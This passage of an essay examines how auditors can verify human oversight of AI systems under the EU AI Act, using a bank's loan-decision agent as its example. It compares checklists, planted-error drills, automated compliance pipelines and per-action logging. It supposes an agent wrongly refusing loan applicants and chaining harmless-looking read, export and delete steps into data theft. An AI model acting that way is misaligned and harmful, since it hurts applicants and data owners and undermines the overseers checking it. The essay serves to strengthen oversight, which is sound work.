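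Twelve monthly entries that say "no change needed" are much weaker evidence. An auditor can test them by taking a wrongful refusal that the bank discovered through a complaint and checking whether the manager's reviews had caught the same fault. The auditor can also compare the reviews with the rule's change history. If the manager ordered a change in March and the software still ran the old version in June, she had less control than her entries suggest.

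Organisations should hold some reviews in response to events rather than on fixed dates. The EDPS wants them to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make staff training obsolete.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Drills and planted errors take time, so companies will be tempted to use a checklist instead. Langer, Lazar and Baum discuss this choice in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (workshop paper 2025, conference volume 2026). Their sample items include that the overseer can intervene with a stop button and that somebody has made her aware of automation bias. An auditor could tick both in a few minutes, and both could be true of an overseer who never looks at the screen.

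Making the list longer doesn't solve this, because one could keep adding items, such as the officer's skills and the length of her shifts, without ever completing it.

The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction must design the study and interpret the results. The findings may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, though a new version of the agent or a new loan officer might be a reason to do so.

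Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so the bank should probably test its officers on a small scale whatever the checklist shows. It could still use the checklist to find missing controls, such as permission for an officer to cancel letters.

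They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can justify afterward whatever it did. The bank can limit this by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. For example, it might commit to changing the officers' working conditions if they catch fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors.

#### Verification plans and automated checks

Recent proposals for checking compliance with the AI Act still assess human oversight mostly through procedures. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's requirements into specific activities and classify each as a control, meaning a process or safeguard that somebody confirms, or as a test that gathers empirical evidence. One activity is to confirm that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. Another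 is to assess whether operators can supervise it and intervene when necessary.

They classify all seven of their human oversight activities as controls, but five of their seven technical robustness activities as tests. One of these tests is "chaos engineering", in which engineers introduce faults into a realistic copy of the system to see whether it still works. The bank could test its oversight arrangements in the same way, and planting errors is a similar method.

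Paul and Nandy (2026) go further in *Governance-as-Code* and automate the checks. They turned their reading of the Act into 43 criteria, seven of them about human oversight, that software can evaluate before and after a company releases a system. The software checks, for example, that each kind of action has an assigned form of oversight, that irreversible actions wait for approval, and that the queue doesn't exceed what reviewers can handle. At the bank, the queue check would raise an alarm if Rule 3 sent 16 files an hour to an officer who can read ten.

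In a comparison with manual audits of two systems, the pipeline found all eight problems that experts had found in an advisory chatbot and all four in a system that writes marketing texts. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. The software therefore saved time mainly on collecting evidence, and most of the remaining work was human judgement.

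The results come from only two systems, and the comparison can't reveal a problem that both the experts and the software missed. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own interpretation of the Act, and that passing means only that a system met the criteria they encoded.

Such choices can greatly change how many answers staff need to check. One of the chatbot's problems was that staff sampled only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. This was far too few to detect a 5 percent deviation in quality with 95 percent confidence, according to the pipeline's assessment. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5 percent are bad, 59 answers would be enough, by the same calculation as for the stop drills. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, staff might need about 370. Paul and Nandy want companies to declare such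 choices so that an auditor can dispute them.

A bank that automated these checks would still have to test whether its officers can recognise a bad answer when they read the sample, because even the right sample size wouldn't show that.

### Evidence for every action, or for the system

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that evidence about an AI agent has to cover each consequential action. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data could combine these harmless-looking steps into a theft. Sirkkavaara therefore wants a recorded decision to permit each such action, deny it or refer it to a person, with the reason and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty matters because a risk score of 0.4 is less reliable if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

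Remy Wehrung replies in the comments that this starts too late, because someone should first have to explain why the agent received all three permissions together. He also worries about proportionality, and points out that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to staff. He argues that outsiders can't check the company's explanation for the permissions without records of what the agent did. By the end, both accept that a company needs the explanation and the records.

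Sirkkavaara has an interest in the outcome because he promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces records of this kind. Vendors of monitoring software would also benefit if authorities demanded evidence for every action. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask what the additional records would prove. Wehrung also wants the monitoring tools to be open to inspection, since a company could otherwise end up relying on software it isn't allowed to examine to prove its compliance.

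The bank needs both kinds of evidence. If the applicant with the new job complains, only a record of her case can show whether anyone could have stopped the letter. A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* doubts that many organisations could show that a particular action was still reversible, because they would have to record this at the time and couldn't reconstruct it from logs later. But a record of one refusal can't show that the agent has started turning away part-time workers, or that the officer misses half of the planted errors.

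Software can easily record every action, but people need time to read the records. The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate for auditing decision logs. The loan agent makes 1,400 decisions in a seven-hour day, so at that rate the bank would have to review 140 of them. At six minutes each, that would occupy two officers for the whole day.
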